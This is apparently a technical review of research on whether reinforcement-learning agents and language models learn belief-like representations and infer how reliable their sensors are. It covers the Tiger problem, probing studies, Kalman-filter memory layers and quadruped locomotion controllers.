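*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) measured how much training adds to what an untrained memory already contains. The task came from experiments on mice, in which a smell predicts a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but on 10% of trials no drink comes. Just after the smell, the probability that a drink is coming is 90%. If none has come by the time half of delivered drinks usually arrive, the probability falls to 82%, and by the time nine-tenths usually arrive, it falls to 47%.

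Recurrent networks were trained only to predict future reward, and a linear probe was then fitted to read the belief over 25 hidden states from their memory. The probe explained 67% of the variation in the belief after training and 41% before. In a version of the task where the reward always came, it explained 61% after training and 38% before. In both versions, the untrained networks therefore reached more than half of the trained networks' score.

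The networks' outputs provide separate evidence that doubt affected their predictions. When the drink always comes, a late one should be less surprising than an early one, because the agent has grown more certain that it is about to arrive. When some drinks never come, a late one should be more surprising. The networks' prediction errors followed both patterns, as did dopamine activity in the mice. However, Hennig and colleagues found that smaller networks could predict value equally well with memories that resembled beliefs less, so a belief-like memory is one of several solutions to this task.

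The strongest recent comparison supports the same conclusion. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the two-way simulation test to bandits with fixed and changing payoffs, a cart with a hidden goal, and the Tiger problem. In the Tiger problem, an agent has to open one of two doors. Opening the door with the treasure gains 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and gives an unreliable report. Opening a door gains points on average only if the agent is more than 91% sure that it hides the treasure. To be that sure, the agent needs two more reports for one side than for the other if reports are correct 80% of the time, and three more if they are correct 70% of the time.

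Kuo and colleagues compared agents trained on reward alone with agents whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward. Both kinds came close to the best possible return on most tasks, but the reward-only agents' memories consistently matched the Bayesian belief less well. On the hardest version of the Tiger problem, where the tiger moves and the reports are unreliable, only the predictive agents approached the best return. Training the predictive agents' memory on reward as well did not make it match the Bayesian belief any better. Prediction gives the memory a separate training target, so the predictive agents' success isn't evidence that reward alone teaches beliefs.

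One of their tasks separates obtaining information from using it. One of ten levers gives 5 points, and the others give 1. An eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1 point, and the exact amount shows which lever gives 5. The reward-only agent learned to pull the eleventh lever first but did not consistently use that information to choose the 5-point lever.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports more extreme failures in recurrent agents trained on tasks governed by a hidden automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states. In 106 cases, probes could not recover the hidden state after training on reward, although networks trained on the correct state could learn it. A more powerful, non-linear probe changed the result in only three of these cases, so the limits of linear probes do not explain most of the failures.

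A transcript-like memory can also be a poor basis for computing a belief. *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) compared fully trained recurrent networks with networks whose recurrent connections stayed random, so that training changed only the output. The networks had to infer one hidden variable whose effect on the observations depended on other variables. The fully trained networks reached the ideal accuracy. The networks with random connections did only as well as an observer that ignores how the variables interact, and on a substantial share of trials they became more confident in a wrong answer as evidence accumulated. Schwarcz trained both kinds on the exact belief in this experiment, so the results show what a trained memory can achieve but not what it learns from reward.

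### A belief about position is not an estimate of the sensor

The memory of any reward-trained agent above could track the belief perfectly without containing an estimate of how good the agent's sensor is. In Mountain Hike, for example, the noise in the altitude measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every episode. Because the noise is constant, training can build that number into the rule that updates the memory, and the belief about position will still widen and narrow correctly.

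The Gaussian tasks of Mikulik and colleagues give a numerical example of this. In each task, a network estimates an unknown mean from noisy readings, and the noise level is the same in every episode. The ideal weights on successive readings are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in one task, and 5/6, 5/11 and 5/16 in another with less noise. A separate network learned each task, so each network could use a fixed sequence of weights regardless of the readings.

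Kuo and colleagues used two levels of accuracy in the Tiger problem, but again trained separate agents for each. They then moved agents trained on 70% accurate reports to a version with 80% accurate ones. The predictive agents had an average return of −15.9, close to the best possible, and the reward-only agents −25.6. The result is useful evidence about generalisation, but it doesn't show that either agent detected the improvement. A policy that treats 80% accurate reports as 70% accurate will listen longer than necessary, but each extra listen loses only one point.

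A researcher could look for an estimate of sensor quality in an agent's memory by drawing a new noise level for each episode of Mountain Hike and counting it as part of the hidden state. The method that Lambrechts and colleagues used for irrelevant variables would then measure how much information the memory holds about the noise level, separately from position. Nayebi's theorems imply that the memory must hold some information about the noise level if the task includes clear-cut decisions that depend on it. Researchers have since tested simulated navigation agents with varying noise.

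### Information that a probe can read may go unused

A probe can also find the belief merely because the agent's output depends on it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) controls for this. It gave ordinary language models long sequences of symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, processes in which an unseen state changes at random and determines the probability of each symbol. It then compared how well linear probes could read the belief with how well they would if the models tracked only the probabilities of the next symbol. The probes did better than that, and the difference was larger where theory predicted it would be. For one process theory predicted no difference, because the next-symbol probabilities already determine the belief, so no linear probe could have shown whether the models tracked the belief or only those probabilities.

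Even a probe that passes such controls shows only that the information is there. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, compared decoded beliefs with actions in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to fetch a key and pass through a locked door on a small grid. Probes of its internal activity could place the agent within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before it reasoned about its move, but only 60.8% of the time afterwards. Yet its actions fitted the decoded belief better after reasoning. The value lost by not choosing the best action under that belief fell from 0.47 to 0.27. So how much information a probe can read is a poor guide to how well the agent acts on it.

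Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's action by editing its activity. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 words or word fragments of the reasoning with activity from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Inserting a sentence that recommended the second-choice action was far more effective. It always changed the preferred action when the model's confidence was below 70%, and did so in 62.5% of cases when confidence was above 95%. They point out that the failed edits don't prove that the model ignores the information, because other edits might have worked. The model could also see the whole grid, so the experiment tests how it uses known facts more than how it uses uncertainty.

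*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) finds a related gap between what agents write and how they answer. In its experiments, language-model agents noted at each turn which answers were still possible. On one group of tasks, most of a base model's premature answers came while its note still listed several possibilities. On another group, 38 to 72% of the premature answers came with an overconfident note. The first kind of error is a failure to act on a reasonable belief, and the second is a bad belief. An experimenter who saw only the answers could not tell the two apart.

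The strongest evidence that a model uses its uncertainty comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They averaged its internal activity separately over 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it was not, all answered correctly, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. The abstention rate was 7.0% with the largest addition and 66.5% with the largest subtraction, while accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7% and 59.2%, respectively. Adding confidence therefore mostly made the model answer more questions, with slightly lower accuracy.

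Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence towards the answers and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This split is less certain than the effect itself because they defined confidence as the gap between the best answer and the abstention option, so the direction they added may partly represent the tendency to abstain. The uncertainty was also about facts the model had or had not learned, whereas the uncertainty of a robot with a dusty sensor is about its observations.

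### An intervention that would separate the two kinds of uncertainty

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* edited a recurrent agent's plans, and a similar edit could test whether an agent with memory uses an estimate of reliability. The edit would have to change how the agent responds to its next observation without changing its best guess. To do this, the experimenter has to find where the memory represents precision. *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction* (2021) tried to read precision from a network's activity separately from the prediction.

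Suppose the trolley robot predicts a distance of 40 cm with a variance of 2, its sensor noise also has a variance of 2, and the next reading is 46 cm. The ideal gain is 0.5, so the estimate should move to 43 cm. If an edit makes the memory represent a less certain prediction, with a variance of 6, the gain should rise to 0.75 and the estimate should move to 44.5 cm. If the edit instead makes the memory represent a noisier sensor, with a variance of 6, the gain should fall to 0.25 and the estimate should move only to 41.5 cm.

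Both edits make the agent less certain, but they should change the weight it gives the next reading in opposite directions. A general signal of low confidence could not produce both effects. The experiment would need an agent whose sensor noise varied during training, because otherwise the agent may have no estimate of the noise to edit.

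## Do agents infer a hidden noise level, or learn one fixed weighting?

A fixed weighting is enough for an agent whose sensor noise never changes, but an agent whose noise level is hidden and varies between episodes can have a reason to infer it during each episode. Agents trained under these two conditions have learned different things.

### Constant noise: steering to a vanished target

Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, trained agents on a steering task that macaques had learned. The agent starts in the middle of a large plain. A target appears between 1 and 4 metres away and vanishes after 0.3 seconds. The agent earns a reward if it stops within 65 cm of where the target was. There are no landmarks, so it has to work out its position by adding up its movements.

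Two inputs tell the agent how fast it is moving. Its last motor command predicts a speed, but the true speed differs from this prediction by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 times the maximum speed, or 40 cm/s. The agent also observes its speed from the apparent motion of the ground, with an error of 0.1 times the maximum, or 20 cm/s. Turning works the same way. Both errors are new at every time step, so estimating the speed is a two-sensor problem that starts afresh each time, and the Kalman gain (the weight on the observation) is the same throughout:

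$$K = \frac{40^2}{40^2 + 20^2} = 0.8$$

Each agent had an actor, which chose its movements, and a critic, used only during training, which estimated the future reward of an action. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of both. The holistic version was a single recurrent module. The modular version had a recurrent module followed by one without memory. In the modular critic, only the second module received the action being evaluated, so the critic's first module could specialise in summarising where the agent was. The researchers trained each of the four combinations of actor and critic from eight random starting points, without giving any of them a target for beliefs or noise levels.

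After training, they froze the networks and raised each of the two noise levels by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 times the maximum speed, which made 25 combinations. They then compared each agent's loss of accuracy with that of two agents that had a Kalman filter in place of the recurrent network. One filter kept the correct gain for the training noise. The other kept the gain for the reverse case, a weight of 0.2 on the observation, in which the prediction was the better input.

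A fixed weight produces a recognisable pattern in such a test. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in estimated speed (cm/s), calculated from the variance formula for two inputs.

| Noise during the test | Fixed weight of 0.8 on the observation | Fixed weight of 0.2 | Weight that follows the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 18 | 32 | 18 |
| Observation noise raised to 100 cm/s | 80 | 38 | 37 |
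| Prediction noise raised to 120 cm/s | 29 | 96 | 20 |

With a fixed weight of 0.8, extra observation noise hurts performance a lot and extra prediction noise hurts it little, while a fixed weight of 0.2 has the opposite effect. An agent that adjusted its weight to the noise would avoid the large drop in performance in both cases.

The losses of the agent with a modular actor and critic most closely matched the first filter's pattern. Agents with holistic critics were more like the second filter, so they had learned to rely on the worse input. They learned better weightings only with ten times as much training or a larger difference between the two noise levels.

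### Why the result points to a fixed weighting

The filter's gain in this comparison could not respond to the test noise. An agent that adjusted well would have lost much less accuracy than the filter when only the observation got worse, so it would not have shared the filter's pattern of losses. The comparison is not conclusive on its own, because Zhang and colleagues measured the correlation between these patterns, which ignores the size of the losses and could have missed a small adjustment.

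The other results make it unlikely that the modular agent tracked reliability to any large extent. When the observation became much noisier than the prediction, the holistic agent did better than the modular one because its weighting, which had been wrong for the training noise, happened to suit the test. If the modular agent had been tracking reliability, it would have switched to the prediction and kept its lead. The researchers also trained agents under 16 combinations of constant noise levels, each between 0 and 0.3 times the maximum speed. The modular agents relied more on whichever input had been more reliable in their own training.

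The agent also could not estimate the two noise levels separately while acting. Its only evidence about them was the difference between the predicted and observed speeds, and the size of that difference didn't show which input had got worse, as with the robot's two distance sensors. The order of the innovations separated the two causes in the trolley example, but it didn't help here because the speed errors were new at each step. The training algorithm could still find a good weighting because the reward depended on the agent's true position, but the trained agent did not receive the reward as an input.

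A fixed weighting can nevertheless make an agent look adaptable. Zhang and colleagues doubled the speed that a given motor command produced, and in another test pushed the agents off course mid-trial. Both changes made the prediction wrong but left the observation informative. Modular agents coped better if they had trained with more accurate observations. The researchers conclude that their modular agents did well because the new tasks favoured what the agents had already learned, and note that animals, unlike their models, can also keep learning in a new task.

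### Hidden noise: when to stop taking readings

Luis and colleagues trained agents on a task in which the noise varied between episodes. The agent takes noisy readings from a source and decides whether the source's true mean is above or below zero. At the start of each episode, the program draws a mean between −0.5 and 0.5 and a noise standard deviation between 0 and 2, and doesn't show either to the agent. The agent can take up to 1,000 readings before it answers, and in some versions each reading carries a penalty. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses points.

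The right moment to answer depends on the noise, as in the stopping calculation with a hidden label. If the mean is 0.25, an agent that takes a fixed number of readings needs about 43 to be right 95% of the time when the noise is 1, and about 173 when the noise is 2.

The length of the episodes therefore shows whether an agent responds to the noise. Suppose an agent ignores the noise and answers as soon as the sum of its readings reaches 8 or −8. If the readings have a mean of 0.25, the agent would take about 31 readings at a noise of 1 but only about 15 at a noise of 2, because larger random errors make the sum reach a limit sooner. Its error rate would rise from about 2% to 27%. An agent that takes longer when the readings are noisier must be responding to the noise in some way.

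Luis and colleagues gave every agent the same actor-critic design and changed only its memory. They tested:

- a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a standard recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its memory each input overwrites;
- a transformer, which looks back over a stored record of past inputs;
- a plain state-space layer, which keeps fading sums of past inputs;
- Mamba, a state-space model in which the current input affects how the memory changes;
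- a state-space layer with an added Kalman filter update.

The Kalman filter layer computes three signals from each observation and the previous action. The first shifts the filter's prediction, the second serves as the filter's observation, and the third gives that observation's noise variance. The layer then applies the Kalman equations separately to each of 128 internal numbers. The equations are built in, but the layer learns to produce all three signals from reward, without being given the true noise level.

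For comparison, an oracle agent received the exact Bayesian estimate of the source's mean and the standard deviation of that estimate, so it only had to learn when to stop.

Among the agents with memory, the one with the Kalman filter layer earned the highest return, and it matched the oracle at noise levels within the training range. It also took more readings than the others, which tended to answer too early. Luis and colleagues mapped its behaviour over 625 combinations of mean and noise, with no penalty for taking readings. Its episodes got longer as the noise increased and shorter as the mean moved away from zero, much like the oracle's. Its stopping rule therefore depended on the hidden noise. The plain state-space layer and Mamba showed the same pattern more weakly, so an agent can learn some of this dependence without a built-in filter.

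In one episode, the true mean was negative but the first two readings were large and positive. An agent with a small plain state-space layer answered wrongly after four readings, while one with a small filter layer kept requesting readings and answered correctly. Luis and colleagues hand-picked this example, but it is consistent with the broader pattern in episode lengths.

They then tested the agents on noise between 2 and 3, higher than any in training. The filter agent still did best among those with memory but did worse than the oracle. This gap is hard to interpret, because the oracle receives a correct estimate and its uncertainty at any noise level, while the other agents have to calculate them from readings unlike those in training. The higher noise also requires longer episodes. With a mean of 0.25 and a noise of 3, 95% accuracy takes about 390 readings, but the agents had trained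 on stretches of at most 256 steps, so some of the gap may come from having to remember for longer.

A single reading in this task can also indicate how noisy the source is. The source's mean is never more than 0.5 from zero, so a reading of 4 almost certainly comes from a noisy source. The filter layer can use this cue because it sets the variance of each observation from that observation. The trolley robot cannot judge noise from a single reading in this way. The stopping task therefore tests a mixture of reading a visible cue and inferring noise from a history.

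### Why the filter's mean can be enough

A Kalman filter computes a mean and a variance, but Luis and colleagues got the best overall results when they gave the policy only the mean. Results also got worse when they let the layer's process noise (how much the hidden state is assumed to move) vary with the input.

Uncertainty may still have been useful to the agents. The test used simulated control tasks with constant noise, where a good estimate may be enough for choosing actions, and the variance affects that estimate through the gain. In the stopping task, the policy must also depend on how certain the estimate is.

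This mean is also a list of 128 numbers whose meaning the network learns, rather than an estimate of the source's mean, so some of the numbers could represent uncertainty. Suppose one is an ordinary average of the readings, and another is an average that treats each reading's variance as the square of the reading, so that large readings count for less. If the filter starts with a very broad belief, readings of 1.2 and 0.8 give averages of 1 and 0.92, while readings of 4.5 and −2.5 give 1 and −0.85. The larger gap between the averages shows that the second pair is more scattered, so the policy could infer the noise without receiving a variance. Luis and colleagues did not probe their trained layers to see whether they did anything like this.

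### Does the filter layer help because it filters noise?

In the control tasks, agents move simulated bodies, such as a walking figure or a pendulum, using observations with added Gaussian noise. Across nine tasks, the filter was the only addition that significantly improved on the plain state-space layer. The filter agent was best or about equal to the best on five. On some tasks, the GRU, Mamba and transformer agents hardly did better than an agent with no memory.

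But the noise in each task stayed at one level, so a fixed weighting was enough. Luis and colleagues also trained agents at several noise levels on six of the tasks. The filter agent coped best with more noise on three of them, the transformer on two and the plain layer on one. These results show how well each design can learn to control a body at a given noise level, but not whether an agent detects a change in the noise.

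The filter layer also helped when there was no noise. It generally matched an agent that received the true state, while the plain layer and the transformer did much worse on some tasks. So part of the filter layer's advantage must come from something other than weighting noisy sensors, such as a more flexible memory or easier training.

Results from POPGym, a collection of memory tasks, support this explanation. On this benchmark, a score of 1 is the maximum:

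| Task | Kalman filter layer | GRU | Mamba | Transformer | Plain state-space layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bandit | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Hard bandit | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Noisy cart and pole, hard | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Noisy pendulum, hard | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Minesweeper, easy | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 | −0.31 |

Adding the filter improved the plain layer most on Minesweeper, which tests recall and has no noisy sensor. The GRU beat the filter layer on the hard bandit and the noisy pendulum, where a filter might be expected to be useful. The GRU had about 40% more parameters than the other designs, which may have helped.

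Designs can also perform differently because some are easier to train. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) found that the GRU was the best memory for its agents and reported that transformers and S4, another state-space model, would not train stably at the scale of its experiments. A poor score for one of these designs is therefore weak evidence that it cannot represent reliability.

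### A separate output for uncertainty

Xiao (2026) tried a simpler addition in a small pilot experiment, reported in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. RWKV is a family of recurrent networks developed for language. Xiao's agents used a simplified imitation of its memory, and one version gave the policy a running mean of the evidence and a running measure of its uncertainty. The agents had to guess a hidden label, +1 or −1, from readings with a hidden noise level between 0.3 and 1.2. A correct guess earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and each wait for another reading lost 0.05.

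| Agent | Average return, training noise | Average return, noise of 1.2 to 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 ± 0.006 | 0.630 ± 0.008 |
| Ordinary summary of the evidence | 0.924 ± 0.008 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
| Mean and uncertainty | 0.919 ± 0.013 | 0.650 ± 0.015 |

The version with an explicit uncertainty did slightly better under the harder noise and slightly worse on the training range. The differences were smaller than the error bars and there were only three training runs, so the experiment doesn't show that either version is better. Xiao calls the result modest but also says it supports the value of explicit uncertainty when conditions change, and the evidence is too weak for that claim.

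The task was also a weak test of memory, since the agent with no memory did almost as well as the others. Under the harder noise, a simple rule would have matched or beaten all three: always take four readings and guess the sign of their sum. This rule would be right about 91% of the time at a noise of 1.5, and its average return over the harder range would be about 0.67. Its return on the training range would be only 0.83, because it wastes time on more readings when the first is already clear. The trained agents had learned to answer quickly when the evidence was good, but they did not wait long enough when the noise exceeded the training range.

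Their confidence also became less accurate. Xiao measured the typical gap between an agent's confidence in its guess and how often such guesses were right. For the version with explicit uncertainty, this gap grew from 2.5 percentage points on the training range to 16 under the harder noise. For the ordinary summary, it grew from 2.4 to 16.4. So a separate output for uncertainty did little to keep the agents' confidence accurate.

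Xiao also trained a version with the correct Bayesian belief as an extra target. It earned 0.921 on the training range but only 0.634 under the harder noise, and it tended to decide sooner. The correct belief for the training range is calculated as if noise above 1.2 never occurs, so copying it more closely should not help when it does.

### When the agent receives the belief ready-made

An agent may fail to account for the reliability of its inputs because it cannot infer that reliability or because it cannot learn to use it. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) removed the first difficulty by giving agents a ready-made belief, represented as a set of particles. They varied only the encoder, which turns the particles into an input for the policy, and trained five agents for each encoder on each of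 eight tasks.

Summarising a belief by its mean and covariance can discard information an agent needs. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot searches for a target in one of two dens, and entering either of two other dens ends the episode with a large penalty. The target has a 0.74 probability of being in the nearer den, 2.4 units from the centre, and a 0.26 probability of being in the farther one, 6.75 units from the centre on the opposite side, so its average position is the centre. The dangerous dens are a mirror image of the safe ones. Swapping the two pairs would leave the mean and covariance unchanged, so the robot cannot use them to tell which dens are safe. Agents given only the mean and covariance found the target in 29% of episodes, compared with 75% for agents using the two best encoders, which processed the individual particles.

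In another task, Diffuse Beacon, five radio beacons send noisy reports of their own locations, and the agent earns a reward for reaching the least reliable one, whose reports are the most scattered. The standard deviations of the reports lie between 0.3 and 0.9, and the largest exceeds the next largest by at least 0.2. At each step, the agent receives 20 sample reports from every beacon, mixed together without labels. Twenty points in two dimensions are enough to estimate a beacon's scatter to within about 11%, and new samples arrive at every step, so the agent has plenty of information.

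Agents trained on reward alone nevertheless did badly. They reached the right beacon in 30% of episodes with the best encoder and 11% with the worst. Choosing a beacon at random would succeed in 20%. When Gupta and colleagues first trained the encoder to predict the location of the noisiest beacon, the success rate rose to 92% with the best design. First training it to reconstruct the particles didn't help, and the best result was 27%. The network that reached 92% could therefore represent the comparison, but it had not learned to do so from reward alone.

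This is strong evidence that rewarding an agent for knowing how reliable its inputs are does not guarantee that it learns to judge their reliability. But the task is harder than weighting two sensors, because the agent has to work out which reports belong together before it can compare their scatter. Gupta and colleagues also used only one training algorithm and 3 million steps on this task, so longer training or a different method might have succeeded.

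### What varied noise and architecture contribute

When noise varies, an agent benefits from tracking reliability only if it can tell from its observations how noisy its inputs are and can use that to earn more reward. In the steering task of Zhang and colleagues, the agent would have needed both varied noise and a way to find out which input had got worse, such as an occasional sight of a landmark. In the stopping task, the agents did learn to respond to the noise level, which they could infer from the scatter of the readings and which affected the best time to answer.

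A built-in filter is not necessary in principle. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a linear recurrent memory can exactly reproduce the logarithm of a belief when the hidden state changes in a deterministic way. A noise level that stays the same for a whole episode is a simple example of such a state. For a label $z$ and a noise level $\sigma$, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

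$$\log P(z, \sigma \mid x_{1:t}) = \text{constant} + \log P(z, \sigma) + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid z, \sigma)$$

The memory can keep one running total for each combination of label and noise level. For example, if the label is +1, a reading of 4.5 adds 3.9 more to the total for noise level 2 than to the total for noise level 1. So a plain memory could infer the hidden noise level by adding up the right quantities.

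But the network first has to compute those quantities, which for Gaussian noise include the square of each reading. The plain state-space layer of Luis and colleagues received its inputs through linear functions, so its memory held only weighted sums of the readings, and the policy had to work out their scatter from these sums. The filter layer could make a reading's weight depend on its size. This may explain part of its advantage over the plain layer, but not its advantage over the GRU and Mamba in the stopping task, since both can also process readings nonlinearly.

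The architecture therefore seems to affect mainly how easily training finds a good solution. The clearest evidence comes from the steering agents, where the holistic design learned the right fixed weighting when it trained for ten times as long. The filter layer may likewise make a good solution easier to find when the noise level is hidden. Luis and colleagues point out that their networks had fewer than a million parameters and that larger ones might learn to reason about probabilities without the filter layer.

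Neither group trained the same agents on the same task with both constant and varied noise, which would separate the effect of varied noise from that of the layer's design. In the stopping task, one set of GRU and filter agents could train with the noise fixed at 1, and another set with noise between 0 and 2. If variation teaches an agent to track reliability, only the second set should take more readings as the noise increases, for both GRU and filter agents. If filter agents trained at a single noise level also did so, the dependence on noise would come from the filter layer's design.

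## Do robots and vehicles learn when to distrust a sensor?

The simulated steering agents could not tell which of their two speed signals had got worse. A walking robot has a better chance of detecting a bad sensor, because its feet soon touch the ground that its cameras measured. Sensor errors are also more dangerous for the robot, since a single step where the cameras wrongly detected ground can make it fall.

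### A gate for terrain measurements

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Sensors in the robot's body measure its joint angles, joint speeds and posture, usually reliably. The controller also reads 52 ground heights around each foot from a map made with laser scanners or depth cameras. This map is often wrong. In the field, a reflective metal floor appeared in it as a trench, snow left it empty, and overhanging branches appeared as tall obstacles.

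The researchers trained two policies in simulation. A teacher policy first learned to walk by reinforcement learning, rewarded mainly for moving at the commanded speed. It received the exact ground heights and quantities that a real robot cannot measure, such as friction. A student policy then learned from the teacher, but received only noisy heights and body-sensor readings. Its training penalised the squared difference between its actions and the teacher's, plus half the squared error in reconstructing the exact heights and hidden quantities from its memory. The researchers then put the student on the real robot without further training.

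Fifty times a second, the student computes

$$b'_t,\, h_{t+1} = \text{RNN}(o_t, l_t, h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma(g_a(b'_t)), \qquad b_t = g_b(b'_t) + \alpha_t \odot l_t$$

Here $o_t$ contains the body-sensor readings, $l_t$ is a list of 96 numbers that summarises the noisy heights, and $h_t$ is the memory. A recurrent network combines these into a provisional belief $b'_t$. A small network, $g_a$, turns this into the gate $\alpha_t$, which is 96 numbers between 0 and 1. Each multiplies the matching number in the height summary, so 1 lets it through and 0 blocks it. Adding the result to a processed version of the provisional belief gives $b_t$, which the policy acts on. Miki and colleagues call $b_t$ the belief state, although it is a list of learned numbers and not a probability distribution.

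The gate resembles a Kalman gain because the network computes a new weight at every step. But a closed gate doesn't completely block the terrain measurements, because they also enter the recurrent network and can reach the policy through $b'_t$. The gate's value therefore doesn't directly measure how much the robot trusts its map.

### Simulated map failures

To imitate a poor map, Miki and colleagues randomly shifted the measured points sideways and changed their heights. Some errors changed for each point at each step, some affected all the points around a foot, and some stayed the same for a whole episode. The errors were small 60% of the time. Another 30% of the time, the program added large offsets at each foot, as when the robot misjudges its own position or walks on soft ground. In the remaining 10%, the errors were so large that the heights contained no useful information. The program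 chose one of these conditions at the start of each episode and again in the middle, without indicating to the student which one it had chosen.

A complete failure is easy to see in a single set of measurements, because neighbouring heights differ wildly. The real robot's software fills gaps in the map with random values, so a covered sensor produces the same cue. A map that is 10 cm too high everywhere looks like ordinary ground, so the student can detect the error only by comparing the map with where the robot's feet land. Training therefore favoured a student that could both recognise visible cues and infer hidden errors from its recent history.

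Miki and colleagues tested which parts of the network mattered. Versions without memory could not reconstruct the hidden quantities, and those with memory but no gate did somewhat worse than the full design. Averaged over ten types of terrain, the gate brought the student's actions 11.5% closer to the teacher's when the noise was small, but only 4.5% closer when it was large. They infer that the gate closes when the measurements are poor. But the network without a gate did almost as well in heavy noise, so it had apparently learned to discount bad measurements too. The gate mainly gave good measurements a more direct route to the policy.

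### When terrain sensing failed

In controlled tests, the researchers compared the map with the ground heights the student reconstructed from its memory. A foam block looked solid, so the robot prepared to step onto it. When its foot sank, the reconstructed height dropped, and it stayed low after the foot left the foam. The robot approached a transparent acrylic block as if the floor were flat, then raised its estimate and changed its gait when it hit the block. When the researchers covered the sensors, the robot bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate and climbed the rest. It landed hard on the way down but kept its balance.

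The robot also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes, about the time a hiking guide suggests for people. It did not fall on the hike or in any other field trial. The new controller reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while an earlier one that used only body sensors began to fail at 20 cm.

The field results show that the controller can keep walking despite bad maps, but not how it does so, because no version trained without noise walked the same routes. The foam test is more informative, but it shows only that the controller corrected its estimate of one block's height. If the robot also inferred that its map was unreliable, it should step more cautiously onto a second and third block that it had not yet touched. Miki and colleagues don't report testing this.

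### How much of this is implicit learning?

The student learned to discount its map implicitly, in that nobody told it how noisy the map was and its training had no target for reliability. But it received the correct action and the exact terrain at every step during training, so it is more like the networks that Orhan and Ma trained on correct answers than an agent that learns from reward alone. In Kuo and colleagues' comparison, memories trained to predict observations matched the ideal belief better than memories trained on reward, which suggests that this difference matters.

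Copying a teacher also limits what the student can do with its uncertainty. The teacher always knows the terrain, so it never needs to be careful. Suppose the teacher lifts a foot 10 cm on flat ground and 30 cm at a step, and the student's noisy map leaves a 20% chance of a step. To minimize the expected squared difference from the teacher's action, the student would lift its foot 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 cm, which is too low to clear the step. A policy trained on reward might lift the foot 30 cm to be safe, or slow down.

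Miki and colleagues acknowledge that their policy uses uncertainty "only implicitly", to estimate the terrain. At the edge of a cliff, the map is blank because the robot cannot see over the edge. The policy treats the ground as continuing there, so the robot might step off.

### From four legs to two

van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei (2023), in *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain*, applied the same teacher, student and gated encoder to Cassie, a two-legged robot, in simulation. They used the same three noise conditions. The student reliably crossed steps of up to 30 cm, while a policy without terrain measurements began to fail at 20 cm. Going downstairs, it managed steps of up to 16 cm almost every time, compared with about 12 cm for the blind policy.

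These tests used the mildest of the three noise conditions, so they are better evidence that seeing the terrain helps than that the student can distrust its sensors. A plot of the reconstructed terrain does show the network removing large false offsets. But the blind policy was better than the student at crossing a trench 50 cm deep. The student tried to step into the trench, perhaps because its training terrain contained no dangerous areas and it never had to learn to avoid them.

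### Giving the policy a variance

In 2024, Brunner, Miki and colleagues, in *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, tried to make ANYmal more cautious by stating its uncertainty explicitly. The team, from ETH Zurich and the Technical University of Munich, had the student predict each hidden quantity $y$ as a mean $\hat y$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, with the loss

$$\frac{(\hat{y} - y)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

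A small variance makes errors add more to the loss, while a large one increases the second term. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the expected squared error, so if the height estimates are typically wrong by 5 cm in some situation, the network should learn to output 25 cm² there. The method needs no noise labels, but it does need the exact heights, which a simulator can provide. Brunner and colleagues also added a measure of disagreement between several networks.

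The policy received these variances as an extra input. After it had learned to copy the teacher, the researchers trained it further on reward, in a simulation that included obstacles the robot could not cross. There, the policy could earn more reward by departing from the teacher's confident behaviour.

For comparison, the researchers trained a policy with the same architecture and two training stages but without the uncertainty estimates. In the test, the robot had to walk over flat ground to a goal, with a region of noisy measurements on the way. They ran each policy 20 times at each noise level and counted how often the robot refused to enter the region. Policies became cautious only after the extra training on reward. With the uncertainty estimates, the robot then began to refuse at lower noise levels than without them.

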